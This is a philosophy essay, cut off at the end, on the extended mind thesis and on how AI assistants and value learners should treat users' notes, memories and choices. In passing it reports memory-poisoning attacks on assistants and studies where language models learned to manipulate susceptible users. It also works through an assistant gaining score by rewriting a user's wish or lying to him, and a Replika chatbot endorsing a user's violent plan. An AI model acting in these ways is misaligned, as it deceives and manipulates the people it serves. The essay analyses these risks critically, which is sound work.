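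If the platform were simply part of the user's mind, keeping the user scrolling would seem to be one of the user's own aims, and it would be hard to say what had gone wrong. Gallagher could reply that a part of someone's thinking can still distort it. He notes, for example, that charities raise more money with the story of one suffering child than with statistics about millions, and he wants researchers to examine critically how institutions steer thought in such ways. For that purpose, he says, where an institution leads someone's thinking matters more than whether it is a cause or a part of that thinking. But anyone who calls the result a distortion needs some idea of what the person would think or want without it.

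Edelman and colleagues hope to supply this with "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value and record how values relate to one another. A list of preferences would not show whether someone scrolls out of friendship or addiction. Klingefjord and colleagues developed one existing method, in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some first gave answers such as telling her that the Bible forbids it, but after reflection mentioned considerations such as whether she could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph.

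In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair. This is good evidence that people would accept the procedure, but not that institutions would serve them better by using it. The interviews may also have helped form the values they recorded, much as choosing between bets can help form a preference. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

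One of their proposals is a new kind of advisor, an AI intermediary that would negotiate with companies for thousands of customers at once. It would pay each company according to how much it improved customers' lives by the customers' own standards. A fitness company, for example, would earn money when its members stayed healthy, instead of charging them for membership. The intermediary's designers would need to keep its earnings separate from the customers' benefits, or they could count its profit once for every customer.

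## Manipulation through a person's notes and tools

Clowes and colleagues use the following case to show how the extended mind thesis bears on manipulation. While Otto is asleep, an intruder changes the museum's address in his notebook from 53rd Street to 43rd. The next time Otto wants to see an exhibition, he walks to 43rd Street. If the notebook entry was Otto's belief, the intruder changed that belief by editing the notebook.

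Someone who holds the embedded view can condemn the intruder too. A general rule against such changes is more contentious because it would forbid helpful changes as well as malicious ones.

### Planting and erasing beliefs

Carter (2020), in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, distinguishes two ways of tampering with what a person believes. Planting gives the person a belief in a way that bypasses their own powers of reasoning and deciding. Erasing also bypasses those powers, but it removes a belief or prevents it from having its usual effects. Otto's intruder did both by replacing 53rd Street with 43rd.

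If the intruder had only torn out the page, Otto would have looked for the address, failed to find it and asked somebody. The planted address gives him no sign that anything is wrong. Erasure is harder to notice on a phone, because a deleted entry leaves no torn edge and Otto may not remember making it. A value learner could then mistake the missing entry for a lack of interest.

Carter's examples involve a future device that connects Otto's brain to an online calendar. In one, a software update adds public holidays to the calendar without telling him. In another, an algorithm deletes entries that it classes as unimportant, such as the weather on a day long past, and the company does not properly explain how it chooses them. Carter thinks both updates violate Otto's freedom of thought. Asking for Otto's consent would not help if the company gave him too little time to find out what he was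 agreeing to.

Carter's definition covers a planted belief if it bypassed the person's faculties and the person cannot easily give it up. The holidays may not meet the second condition, since Otto could perhaps delete them in a moment. Carter allows that planting a belief the person could give up may also be a violation, but then something besides the definition has to explain why. Otto could cross out 43rd Street in his notebook in a second, but he leaves it there because he doesn't know it is wrong.

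### Whether damaging a device is assault

Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, argue that damaging someone's device can be a personal assault. Their argument has two premises:

1. Deliberately harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties is personal assault.
2. An outside device can be such a part if the person has integrated it closely enough into their thinking.

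Carter and Palermos give the example of two people whose laptops a hacker has disabled. One laptop is new. The owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. Carter and Palermos conclude that the hacker has damaged the first person's property but assaulted the second person.

Their most persuasive example is Neil Harbisson, an artist born without colour vision who has a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012, police at a demonstration tried to pull it off his head because they thought he was filming them. Carter and Palermos imagine that the police had damaged only the device, so that he heard the wrong sound for each colour. This seems worse than breaking a camera, but a court could consider how much he had lost without deciding that the device was part of him, just as it could award more to the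 owner of the older laptop.

American judges have already protected phones in this way. In 2014, the Supreme Court overturned David Riley's conviction because the police had searched his phone without a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might think phones were part of human anatomy. Carter and Palermos acknowledge that the case was about searches and did not make damaging a phone an assault.

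Their argument may not apply to Otto's notebook. They count a device as integrated only if it and its user continuously affect each other, and they say a shopping list or a friend's stored phone number fails this test because the influence runs one way. A plain list of addresses would seem to fail too. But they also mention someone in the 17th century who carried a quill and paper everywhere as a possible early case of extended memory, so they might make an exception for Otto.

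One objection is that people can replace a device but not a part of the brain. Carter and Palermos reply that an attack on someone's limb would still be an assault if surgeons could fit an equally good bionic one. They concede that backups make damage to today's hardware less worrying, but say this doesn't apply to attacks on the online accounts that hold the backups. They conclude only that the idea deserves serious consideration. Chalmers puts the point more strongly in a remark quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*, saying that if the extended mind thesis is right, stealing his smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft.

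Palermos returned to the subject in a 2025 book, and Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, worries that rethinking personal integrity along these lines could lead to "undue assimilation". The case of the sleeping Otto is a good reason to share the worry. If someone burned his notebook, Otto would know it was gone and could ask for directions. The intruder who changed one digit left him with a notebook that seems to work perfectly. A backup would restore the burned notebook, but one made after the intruder's visit would contain the false address. The intruder's act is closer to forgery than to assault, because Otto takes the new address for something he wrote himself.

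### Comparing the notebook with the brain

Many people find direct interference with the brain especially alarming. Buller (2025), in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, traces this alarm to the view that the mind is private and internal, and that brain interventions are a unique threat to it. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks an intervention is not especially bad just because it is internal, and argues in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* that this follows from the extended mind thesis.

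*Against Strong Ethical Parity* compares two versions of Levy's ethical parity principle. In the strong version, the mind extends into the environment, so altering the external things people think with is morally equivalent to altering their brains, other things being equal. In the weak version, the two are equivalent only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes outside it.

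*Against Strong Ethical Parity* objects that the strong version assumes, without saying so, that everything contributing to the workings of a mind has the same moral value. It compares covering up the page on which someone is doing sums with using magnetic pulses to disable the part of their brain that calculates. Most people would say that covering the page is less bad, even if the page and the brain were both contributing to the calculation. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) also rejects the strong version and substantially modifies the weak one.

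The weak version is more useful because it makes people state their reasons for objecting to an interference. Suppose a surgeon changed Inga's memory of the address from 53rd Street to 43rd while she slept. The operation could injure her, and the change might be permanent, whereas Otto's intruder put him at no medical risk, and Otto can correct the entry with a pen. But neither Inga nor Otto agreed to the change, and both will now act on a false address without questioning it. The intruder's act is therefore less serious than the surgeon's, but wrong for some of the same reasons. This comparison doesn't require the notebook to be part of Otto's mind.

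In a later talk, Levy defended the view that only an intervention's effect on the person matters, not the means used, against an objection from Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. They argue that direct interventions bypass people's psychological capacities, and that the resulting states are less under people's control and reflect less of who they are.

The objection is a good one, but it doesn't show that all outside changes are safe. If a stranger tells Otto that the museum is on 43rd Street, he can question whether the stranger is reliable. He doesn't question the forged entry, because he decided long ago to trust his notebook. Both claims reach him through his senses, but the forger has bypassed his judgment almost as completely as the surgeon bypassed Inga's.

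### Corrections that nobody announces

One possible rule is that nobody may alter a person's mind, including any outside parts of it, without that person's prior consent. Clowes and colleagues observe that this rule would give people a veto over the opinions of any friend or spouse who counted as part of their minds. They also test the rule with an app that displays facts about women's basketball in front of the user's eyes. The app's maker discovers a bug that sometimes produces wrong answers and fixes it without telling the user, which the rule would forbid if the app counted as part of the user's mind.

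The rule would forbid correcting the app's error if the app was part of the user's mind, even though the user relied on it for accurate facts. Clowes and colleagues think leaving the error in place could be as objectionable as malicious tampering.

The maker could be required to tell users about each correction, but Clowes and colleagues doubt that this would make much difference, since few users would object. Notifying users could also reduce their privacy, because the maker would have to know how to reach them, and the best protection may be for the maker to know nothing about them. The privacy objection is weaker, because the app could show a list of recent corrections to whoever opened it.

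Privacy raises a harder problem. A company that wanted to avoid interfering with its customers' minds would first have to find out which of its records were parts of those minds. That depends on how often each customer uses a record and how much they trust it, so the company would have to monitor its customers closely, which would itself intrude on their privacy.

Clowes and colleagues approve of the silent correction, while Carter objects to the silent addition of public holidays, although the holidays were presumably correct too. Both verdicts can be right if permission depends on what the person set the tool up to do. Carter notes that the case would be different if Otto had arranged for the dates to appear. The basketball fan did arrange something like this by choosing a service that supplies facts, whereas Otto wanted a place for things he had decided to record.

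On this account, an assistant could correct 51st Street to 53rd in a map that Twin Otto consults, but it should ask before making the same change in his diary. He might have written "51st Street" because he had agreed to meet his daughter there before going to the museum. The assistant would have even less excuse to silently correct an entry such as "I don't eat meat", since no map or timetable could show that he was wrong to write it.

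### Notes that rivals can reach

Sterelny (2004), in *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind*, gave a general reason to expect tampering. The parts of a single body mostly benefit from one another's success, so evolution tends to make the signals between them reliable. But notebooks are in what Sterelny calls a "common and often contested" space, where other people and animals may gain by hiding or faking information. Clark gives the example of a cat that stops while crossing a lawn and looks hard even when the way seems clear.

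Sterelny concludes that a sensible owner has to stay wary of outside information. Someone who is wary of information doesn't endorse it automatically, whether it comes from a notebook or from another person's advice. So if Otto checks his entries for signs of tampering, the notebook is not part of his mind, but if he doesn't, anyone who can reach it can deceive him.

Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, replies that being on guard need not take attention. Otto would notice a stranger's handwriting without trying. He could write in code, or keep his notes on a phone with a password and automatic backups. Parsell also suggests that if the brain works like a neural network, with its information spread across many connections, it could apply its defences against cheats without extra effort.

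These are good answers to the worry about effort, but they are less reassuring about security. A password keeps out strangers, but not the company that runs the app or an assistant that Otto has allowed to edit his notes. Because the notes are typed, Otto also can't check the handwriting to see whether he wrote them.

Clark replies that people often let their guard down, even about what is in front of them. In experiments on change blindness, viewers of a short film fail to notice large changes to the scene while attending to something else. Clark thinks they miss the changes because they rely on the scene to stay the same, and so use it as a memory. He proposes that the less guarded someone is about a source of information, the more that source resembles an inner one.

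Clark accepts that if somebody tampers with Otto's notebook, and Otto notices and becomes cautious, the notebook stops being part of his mind. The same happens if Otto becomes suspicious for no good reason. Clark compares this to people who believe aliens are putting thoughts into their heads and begin to treat their own thoughts as warily as reports from outside.

This answers Sterelny, but it makes being part of a person's mind a poor reason for special protection. Suppose an intruder alters the notebook on Monday night, and Otto finds out and starts checking every entry. A second intruder on Tuesday night would then be interfering with his property but no longer with his mind. Otto would lose the special protection because he took sensible precautions, while a more careless owner would keep it.

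### Who gains from tampering

Spurrett, in *The Extended Cuckoo*, complains that supporters of extended cognition dwell on its benefits. Others can also interfere with each step of thinking that takes place outside the body. Some jumping spiders hunt web-building spiders by shaking their webs. They shake the web one way to provoke a smaller spider to attack, and another way to bring a larger one over to investigate. If a web is part of its owner's cognitive system, as some biologists have argued, the hunter is interfering with its prey's thinking without touching its body.

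Sterelny later argued that tampering is mainly a danger between individuals, as when someone alters Otto's notebook. Changing the maps in a subway station to mislead one passenger would be expensive, and passengers use different copies at unpredictable times. Spurrett replies that not every shared tool is protected in this way. A ship may carry only one chart of a dangerous coast, and a casino's owner controls everything its customers see. A company can similarly control what people see in a single app, and can test many versions on them to find the most profitable one. Spurrett predicts that manipulation will probably occur wherever it is profitable and somebody can discover how to do it.

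AI assistants that keep notes about their users between conversations create an opening for this kind of manipulation. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a third party could plant false entries in ChatGPT's stored memory and so affect later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies had been trying to plant entries in assistants' memories so that the assistants would favour those companies in recommendations. The companies stood to gain from this, as Spurrett's prediction would suggest.

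A user may never read the entries an assistant keeps, so a planted entry can change what the assistant does without changing the user's conscious beliefs. It can also mislead a value learner about what the user wants. Suppose a travel assistant finds "prefers the Hotel Belmont" in its memory of a customer. Before reading the entry, the assistant thought there was a 10% chance that the customer preferred that hotel. If the customer does prefer it, the chance of finding such an entry is 50%. The table shows how confident the assistant should be in the preference after reading the entry, depending on how often outsiders plant one for customers who don't prefer the hotel.

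| Chance of a planted entry if the customer does not prefer the hotel | Probability that the customer prefers the hotel |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.10 |

In the bottom row, the entry is equally likely whatever the customer prefers, so it is not evidence of their preferences. Sterelny's advice therefore suits the assistant, even if it does not suit Otto. A person with a failing memory may have to trust his notes to get through the day, but a system that reads them can consider who else might have written them.

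### An assistant that gains by rewriting the wish

An assistant can itself gain by tampering with its user's notes if its designers reward it for fulfilling whatever wish the notes contain. Suppose Otto has written "visit the museum" in a notebook that his assistant can edit, and the assistant scores 10 points if it fulfils the wish written there at the end of the day. A trip to the museum succeeds with probability 0.5, because the queue is often too long, while a trip to the shop next door succeeds with probability 0.95.

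If the assistant leaves the notebook alone and takes Otto to the museum, it can expect 10 × 0.5 = 5 points. If it changes the entry to "visit the shop" and takes him there, it can expect 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 points. A system that maximizes its expected score will change the entry, even though nobody intended it to deceive Otto.

The designers could instead score the assistant by the original entry. It would then get no points for taking Otto to the shop, so it would have no reason to change the notebook. But suppose Otto's feet begin to hurt at lunchtime, and he changes the entry from the museum to the shop himself. The assistant would still score only for the museum, so it would keep trying to take him there.

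A better rule would score the assistant by the latest wish that Otto wrote himself, provided it could tell his entries from everyone else's.

| Wish used for scoring | Expected score for leaving the entry and visiting the museum | Expected score for rewriting the entry and visiting the shop | Where the assistant takes Otto if he changes the entry to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the notebook contains now | 5 | 9.5 | The shop |
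| The original entry | 5 | 0 | The museum |
| The latest entry by Otto himself | 5 | 0 | The shop |

Even this rule leaves the assistant with a reason to influence Otto. Suppose it has a 20% chance of talking him into changing the entry, and takes him to the museum if it fails. Its expected score is 0.2 × 9.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.9, which is better than 5. It could try to persuade him by truthfully saying that the queue is long or by falsely saying that the museum is shut. Either method earns the same score if it works, so the designers would need a separate rule against lying to him.

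The extended view makes the rewritten wish harder to criticise. Suppose Otto has forgotten about the museum by the afternoon and relies entirely on the notebook. On the embedded view, the assistant has falsified a record of what he wanted and then acted on it. On the extended view, the entry may be his standing desire, in which case he now wants to visit the shop and the assistant has given him what he wants. A supporter of the extended view can still object to how he came to want it. But a designer who told the assistant only to satisfy Otto's present desires, and counted the notebook's entries among them, would have allowed it to choose those desires by rewriting the notebook.

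*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies this kind of problem in a model where a person's preferences can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. It shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they would not want. It then compares eight ways of defining the system's goal. Each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious, which suggests that no simple change to the scoring would solve the problem for Otto.

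Later experiments showed language models learning to exploit such an incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, a model could learn to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest. Checking a model's behaviour with typical users could therefore miss the problem, though experiments with simulated users do not show how often it happens to real people.

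Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, which would address some of this. Whether the limit would stop the assistant from rewriting Otto's wish depends on how the designers model the notebook. If they count the entry as one of his preferences, changing it counts toward the limit. If they treat the notebook as an ordinary object, their model also has to predict that Otto will adopt whatever wish he reads there. Otherwise the assistant could replace the museum with the shop in his notebook without the model registering any change in what he wants.

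## When the assistant becomes one of the person's tools

People increasingly think with AI assistants, so an assistant can change what its user wants without altering any notes. Used this way, it could play the same role as Otto's notebook. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines a cognitive extender as something outside the body, physical or virtual, that works so closely with a person's thinking that its benefit disappears when the person no longer has it. An AI extender is one that runs on AI.

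Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation as an example. Someone who has a program translate a whole novel has handed the task over, and the program does not extend that person. Someone who studies the translation and picks up its turns of phrase has learned something and no longer needs the program for it. In their view, the program extends only someone who works with it regularly, knows where it tends to fail and corrects it there.

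A supporter of the embedded view could accept this definition and call the program a very useful aid. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* considers a similar reading, in which AI lets people act as if their natural intelligence had improved.

Unlike a notebook, an AI extender learns about its user. Hernández-Orallo and Vold imagine one detecting that a person tends to use a particular word just before making a compelling argument, then suggesting that word to prompt more such arguments. A value learner that helped someone all day could become such an extender. It would then be estimating what the person wants while doing part of that person's thinking.

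In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine Helen, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease whose glasses label objects, recognise her relatives and guide her through town. They think such devices are in some ways more like helpful people than notebooks, with the advantage that nobody has to do the helping. This is an advantage only if the device has no interests of its own.

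### Whether a chatbot can meet the conditions

Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but a sensible user checks what a chatbot tells them. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude that a well-used language model fails the condition of automatic endorsement, because its user consults it like a reference book. They prefer the idea of an AI extender, which does not require automatic endorsement.

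Some users don't check what the assistant tells them. Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) mentions a New York lawyer who used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief containing made-up citations and quotations. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, ChatGPT was more plausibly part of this lawyer's mind than part of the mind of a colleague who looked up every case. This is odd but not absurd, since people also trust memories that are wrong. If Gallagher is right that checking is a kind of thinking, the chatbot could be part of the colleague's mind too.

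Margondai and colleagues describe two studies of how closely people attend to AI output. In a survey by Lee and others, 319 knowledge workers described 936 times they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Kosmyna and others asked 54 people to write essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. In the first session, 83% of those who used the model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

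Neither result shows how often people accept a wrong answer. The survey relied on people's own reports, and the essay study was small and has drawn published criticism of its analysis. But if people barely remember the essays they submitted, a value learner should treat the text as weak evidence of their opinions.

Another difference between a notebook and an assistant is that Otto decides when to open his notebook. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) found that this mattered when they asked, in *ChatGPT, extended*, whether a language model could have an extended mind of its own. They built Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. When someone types a question, an app searches 58 of Clark's publications and sends the question and the most relevant passages to a GPT model. The model alone did not recognise "wideware", one of Clark's terms, but Digital Andy explained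 it correctly.

The model also did quite well without the search when the researchers told it to answer as Clark, so its training data probably included his work. Smart and colleagues did not think this ruled out an extended mind, because Inga could use a notebook even though she remembered the address, and the notebook would then guide her just as Otto's guides him. They still concluded that Digital Andy is not an extended system, because the app starts every search and the model only receives the results, but they say they don't all agree about how much this matters.

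A model that decides when to search would be closer to Otto. If it searched Otto's notebook, the notebook might be part of both his extended system and the model's.

The same test separates different uses of an assistant. Someone who asks it for a synonym starts the exchange, as Otto does, but someone who receives unrequested suggestions does not. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (White, Clark and colleagues, 2025) discusses homes and classrooms where background systems learn about people who take no deliberate action to use them, and finds that the trust-and-glue conditions describe this relationship badly.

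### Words and opinions that the assistant supplies

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, describe someone at a conference who finds the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't think of the right word to criticize his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker gratefully adopts it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo expect AI to supply more and more of these words. They call the result "midtended" cognition because it falls between what a person intends and what a passive tool extends.

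They argue that older theories assumed only the person contributes anything purposeful. On that assumption, the less a user notices a tool, the more reasonable it is to treat it as part of the user. A smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements is a counterexample, because the player may notice nothing while the racket changes the shot.

In their example, the speaker already held the opinion and lacked only the word. A speaker with no settled view of Deleuze might have accepted "dense" or "beautiful" just as readily. A learner can't distinguish these speakers from the finished sentence alone. It also needs data on what the assistant suggested and whether the speaker tends to reject suggestions that don't fit.

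Supporters of the enactive approach, who see thinking as the activity of living beings that maintain themselves and interact with others, have a different objection. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, say that two people in conversation can make sense of things together because each is autonomous. A language model isn't autonomous in this sense, since it depends on people to keep it going and has no standards of its own. So they deny that talking with one is shared thinking, but they don't consider it ordinary tool use either, because people take on the model's ways of using language.

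They also point out that a friend who keeps hearing about the same problem might get tired of it, worry about the person or question their version of events. A chatbot can keep the same tone and, if someone sets it up that way, agree every time.

This is a good objection to treating a chatbot as a partner in thought, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can't be part of someone's mind. Otto's notebook isn't autonomous either, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold require that an extender not be autonomous, by which they mean only that it doesn't carry out tasks on its own. By their standard, the same assistant might extend its user while the two revise a letter together, and be a separate worker when it manages the user's calendar alone.

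### A learner that confirms its own guess

Suppose an assistant offers a user the same two options, A and B, a hundred times and always lists A first. The user is indifferent between them but takes whichever comes first 70% of the time, so they choose A about 70 times. If the assistant treats its own list as part of the user's thinking, it will infer that the user has a 70% preference for A. It would infer that the user is indifferent if it accounted for how strongly the order affects them.

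The noisy-choice model shows where the two learners differ. With A listed first, it becomes:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(preference + order)))

"Preference" is how much more the user likes A than B, and "order" is how much being listed first favors A. The two must add up to about 0.85 to give a 70% chance of choosing A. The first learner sets order to zero, so it estimates preference at 0.85. The second uses the correct value for order, 0.85, which leaves nothing for preference.

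The hundred choices show only the total, so the second learner must have found out about the order effect in some other way. The simplest way to detect it is to list B first in half of the choices. The table shows the average results for two users who would look the same if A were always listed first.

| User | Times A is chosen when listed first | Times A is chosen when listed second |
|---|---|---|
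| Indifferent, but takes the first option 70% of the time | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Prefers A and ignores the order | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

The mistake can reinforce itself if the assistant uses its estimate to decide the order. Suppose it always lists first the option the user has chosen more often, and picks the order at random when the two are tied. If the indifferent user chooses A the first time, there is a 57% chance that B never catches up. Even if B does catch up, one option eventually takes a permanent lead. Two equally indifferent users could therefore end up with opposite profiles, and each assistant would keep recording choices that seem to confirm its mistaken estimate.

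A supporter of the extended mind thesis could reply that the user and the assistant together do choose A 70% of the time. This is true, and it predicts the choices well while A stays at the top. But it doesn't help the assistant decide which option to list first, because they would choose A 30% of the time if the assistant listed B first. If the assistant used the 70% figure to decide, it would be following a preference that its own list had produced.

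The supporter can avoid this by treating the list as a biased part of the user's mind and correcting for the bias. Someone who holds the embedded view would make the same correction but treat the list as an outside influence. On either view, the learner has to include itself in its model of the user.

Mistaking indifference for a preference may do little harm, but the same mistake could hurt someone on a diet. Callum's assistant offers him a takeaway on 20 of 40 evenings, and he accepts 12 times. On the other 20 evenings, he orders 2 takeaways without prompting. If the assistant ignores the effect of its offers, it counts 14 takeaways in 40 evenings, or 35%, and infers that he likes them. It then starts offering one every evening, and over the next 40 evenings he orders 24, or 60%. His liking for takeaways seems to have grown by more than two-thirds, although he responds to offers exactly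 as before.

A learner that accounts for its own offers can see that each one raises the chance of a takeaway from 10% to 60%, but it can't tell from this whether Callum wants the offers. A tired parent who was glad of the reminder could produce the same figures. Callum wants to lose weight and also wants the takeaway, so correcting for the offers doesn't reveal which he would put first, just as Marta's steak didn't show whether she still endorsed her note about meat. The assistant could ask him in the morning, when he isn't hungry, whether it should stop. If he says yes, his habit of giving in at seven o'clock is a poor reason to continue.

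An assistant could also use information about someone's weak moments to help them. Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine a system that learns where a particular smoker is most tempted to smoke and suggests walking routes that avoid those places. A system that earned a commission from restaurants could use the same kind of information to time its offers to Callum. If the learner counted those offers as part of his mind, it would treat them as his own cravings and fail to account for the restaurants having paid for them.

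### Delusions that develop in conversation

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, his companion chatbot on the app Replika. As Osler recounts, Chail told Sarai he was a trained assassin, and it responded with approval. It also assured him the plan could work.

Osler calls this a distributed delusion, one that spans a person and an AI system and develops as they interact. It can begin with the system's mistake, such as inventing an event that the person then remembers as real. It can also begin with the person, as it did with Chail, whom doctors had diagnosed with delusions. The chatbot then affirms the false belief and adds to it.

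On this account, how involved a chatbot is in someone's thinking depends partly on how much they trust it and how far it adapts to them. Osler thinks chatbots are unusually seductive because they work both as a tool for thinking and as something like another person. Otto's notebook can preserve a false belief, but it can't tell him he is right. When a couple remember a holiday together, they can correct each other, and their agreement gives each some reason to trust the memory.

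A chatbot's agreement may give a person no reason to become more confident in a belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a colleague is plotting against them. They tell a candid friend, who agrees with such suspicions 70% of the time when they are true and 10% of the time when they are false. If the friend agrees, the probability should rise to 64%. If a chatbot agrees 90% of the time whether or not the suspicion is true, its agreement is no evidence, and the probability should stay at 20%. But if the person gives the chatbot's agreement the same weight as the friend's, they will also reach 64%. If they treat three such conversations as the independent opinions of three friends, they will reach 99%.

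On the embedded view, the delusion was Chail's and Sarai encouraged it. Separating the chatbot from Chail makes it easier to ask what Replika's makers should have done differently. Osler's description has the advantage of directing attention to the whole course of the conversations. A search for false statements by the chatbot could miss how a belief grew as each side built on what the other had said.

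A value learner reading such conversations should not count the chatbot's replies as the user's thoughts. It should also treat the user's own messages with care, since some may repeat ideas that the chatbot introduced. What the user says to friends, or said before the conversations began, may be better evidence of what they want.

### Changing or withdrawing a model that people rely on

OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) cite an estimate that this affected 800,000 users, many of whom objected. Bye and Kuhlmann criticize commentators for treating the users' accounts of their loss as symptoms of dependency rather than as testimony. They argue that institutions should presume that people can interpret their own experience until there are grounds to think otherwise.

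Vold and Hernández-Orallo make the stronger demand that the makers of AI extenders not update them, discontinue them or gain access to their data without the user's informed consent. They add that, on a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, modifying an AI extender is comparable to modifying the brain. Hernández-Orallo and Vold had earlier argued that people should not lose parts of their extended minds because they can no longer afford them.

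Whether or not Helen's glasses are part of her mind, the company needs a good reason to withdraw the service. If it switched the service off one afternoon, she might not be able to find her way home. A person could also end up worse off than if they had never had the tool, because their own skills declined while they used it.

The evidence for such a decline is mixed. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect this rate, and that other measures of performance did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues also cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older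 adults, which linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

A company can't infer from this whether its users will cope without its product. Hernández-Orallo and Vold sensibly recommend that certification of an extender cover what happens when it changes or stops working, as well as how it performs in normal use.

Requiring everyone's consent is harder to defend, especially when many people share one model. If 1% of 800,000 users refused an update, the company would have to maintain the old version for 8,000 people or overrule them. Some updates also fix dangerous faults. If Replika's makers had wanted to stop Sarai from approving of violent plans, Chail might well have refused the update, but that would not have been a reason to leave Sarai unchanged.

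An assistant that learns changes every day, so nobody could consent to each change separately. Helen could agree in advance to let her glasses learn new faces, but she would not thereby be agreeing to a new version that showed her advertisements. The test is what she set the device up to do, as it is with corrections to a map or a diary.

Vold and Hernández-Orallo recognise that some people may feel so attached to an extender that they resist any change to it, because it would seem like a change in their own personality. They also think a planned, temporary removal can be useful. People with hearing aids learn how much they depend on them by comparing what they hear with and without them, and a user of an AI extender could learn this in a similar way. Helen would need someone with her while her extender was removed.

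They also suggest that an AI extender could be more dependable than another person, because its user can own it and carry it everywhere. They discuss Bray's 2008 suggestion, made in a psychiatry journal, that people with borderline personality disorder may rely on those close to them to help control their emotions, which would explain why they are devastated when those people leave. An AI extender might provide some of the same help without leaving. But this advantage depends on the user controlling the system, which a subscription doesn't allow. GPT-4o's users did not own the model, and OpenAI could withdraw it from all of them at once.

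For some users, losing GPT-4o may have been more like losing a companion than losing part of their own mind. Comparing the model to the brain doesn't explain that kind of loss, and people have no general right to stop a friend from changing or leaving. But a company that has encouraged people to become attached to its product is in a different position from a friend. Someone who holds the embedded view can argue on these grounds for early notice and a period when the old model stays available, without giving each user a veto.

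An update to the assistant can also mislead the learner. Suppose the new version lists B first instead of A. The indifferent user, who used to choose A 70% of the time, now chooses it 30% of the time. A learner that treats the list as part of the user's thinking will record a sudden change of mind, even though only the assistant changed.

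## What assistants do with notes and files, and what they should do

An assistant that allows for its own influence still needs evidence of what its user wants, and much of that evidence is in the user's emails, documents and messages. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that gathers this evidence by watching a person's screen. The system produces a general user model, or GUM, a list of short statements about the person's behaviour, knowledge, beliefs and preferences, each with a score for how confident the system is in it.

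When the person types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot, and an AI model describes what has changed. The system then works through four steps:

1. It checks whether the person would expect it to record this information. The check should block a bank password, for instance.
2. A language model writes statements about the person that would fit the description. It gives its reasons, scores its confidence in each statement from 1 to 10 and estimates how quickly the statement will go out of date.
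3. The system looks up earlier statements on the same subject.
4. The language model revises the earlier statements in the light of the new ones and scores them again.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has recorded, with a confidence of 6, that the user sometimes looks at ice cream recipes while writing. The user then sends some recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The system replaces the statement with a stronger one, that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, and raises the confidence to 10, which is high for so little evidence.

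Shaikh and colleagues also built Gumbo, an assistant that uses these statements to make suggestions. In their main example, a friend's wedding invitation appears on the user's screen. The model contains statements that the user is probably going to the wedding (0.8), has no suitable clothes (0.6) and needs to save money (0.5). Gumbo suggests hiring a cheap suit and searches for a shop.

To decide whether a suggestion is worth an interruption, Gumbo estimates the probability P that the user would find it useful, the benefit if so, the cost of a useless interruption and the cost of failing to make a useful suggestion. It interrupts if this has the higher expected value, which works out as:

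P > cost of useless interruption / (benefit + cost of missed suggestion + cost of useless interruption)

Suppose the suit is a useful suggestion only if all three statements are true, and the statements are independent. P is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. If the benefit is 6, and the harm from an unwanted suggestion or a missed useful one is 1, Gumbo should interrupt whenever P is above 1/8, so it makes the suggestion. But if it ordered a suit without asking, and the harm from an unwanted suit were 20, P would have to be above 20/27, or about 0.74. The researchers had a similar reason for letting Gumbo carry out only steps with no irreversible effects.

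### How well the statements fit the person

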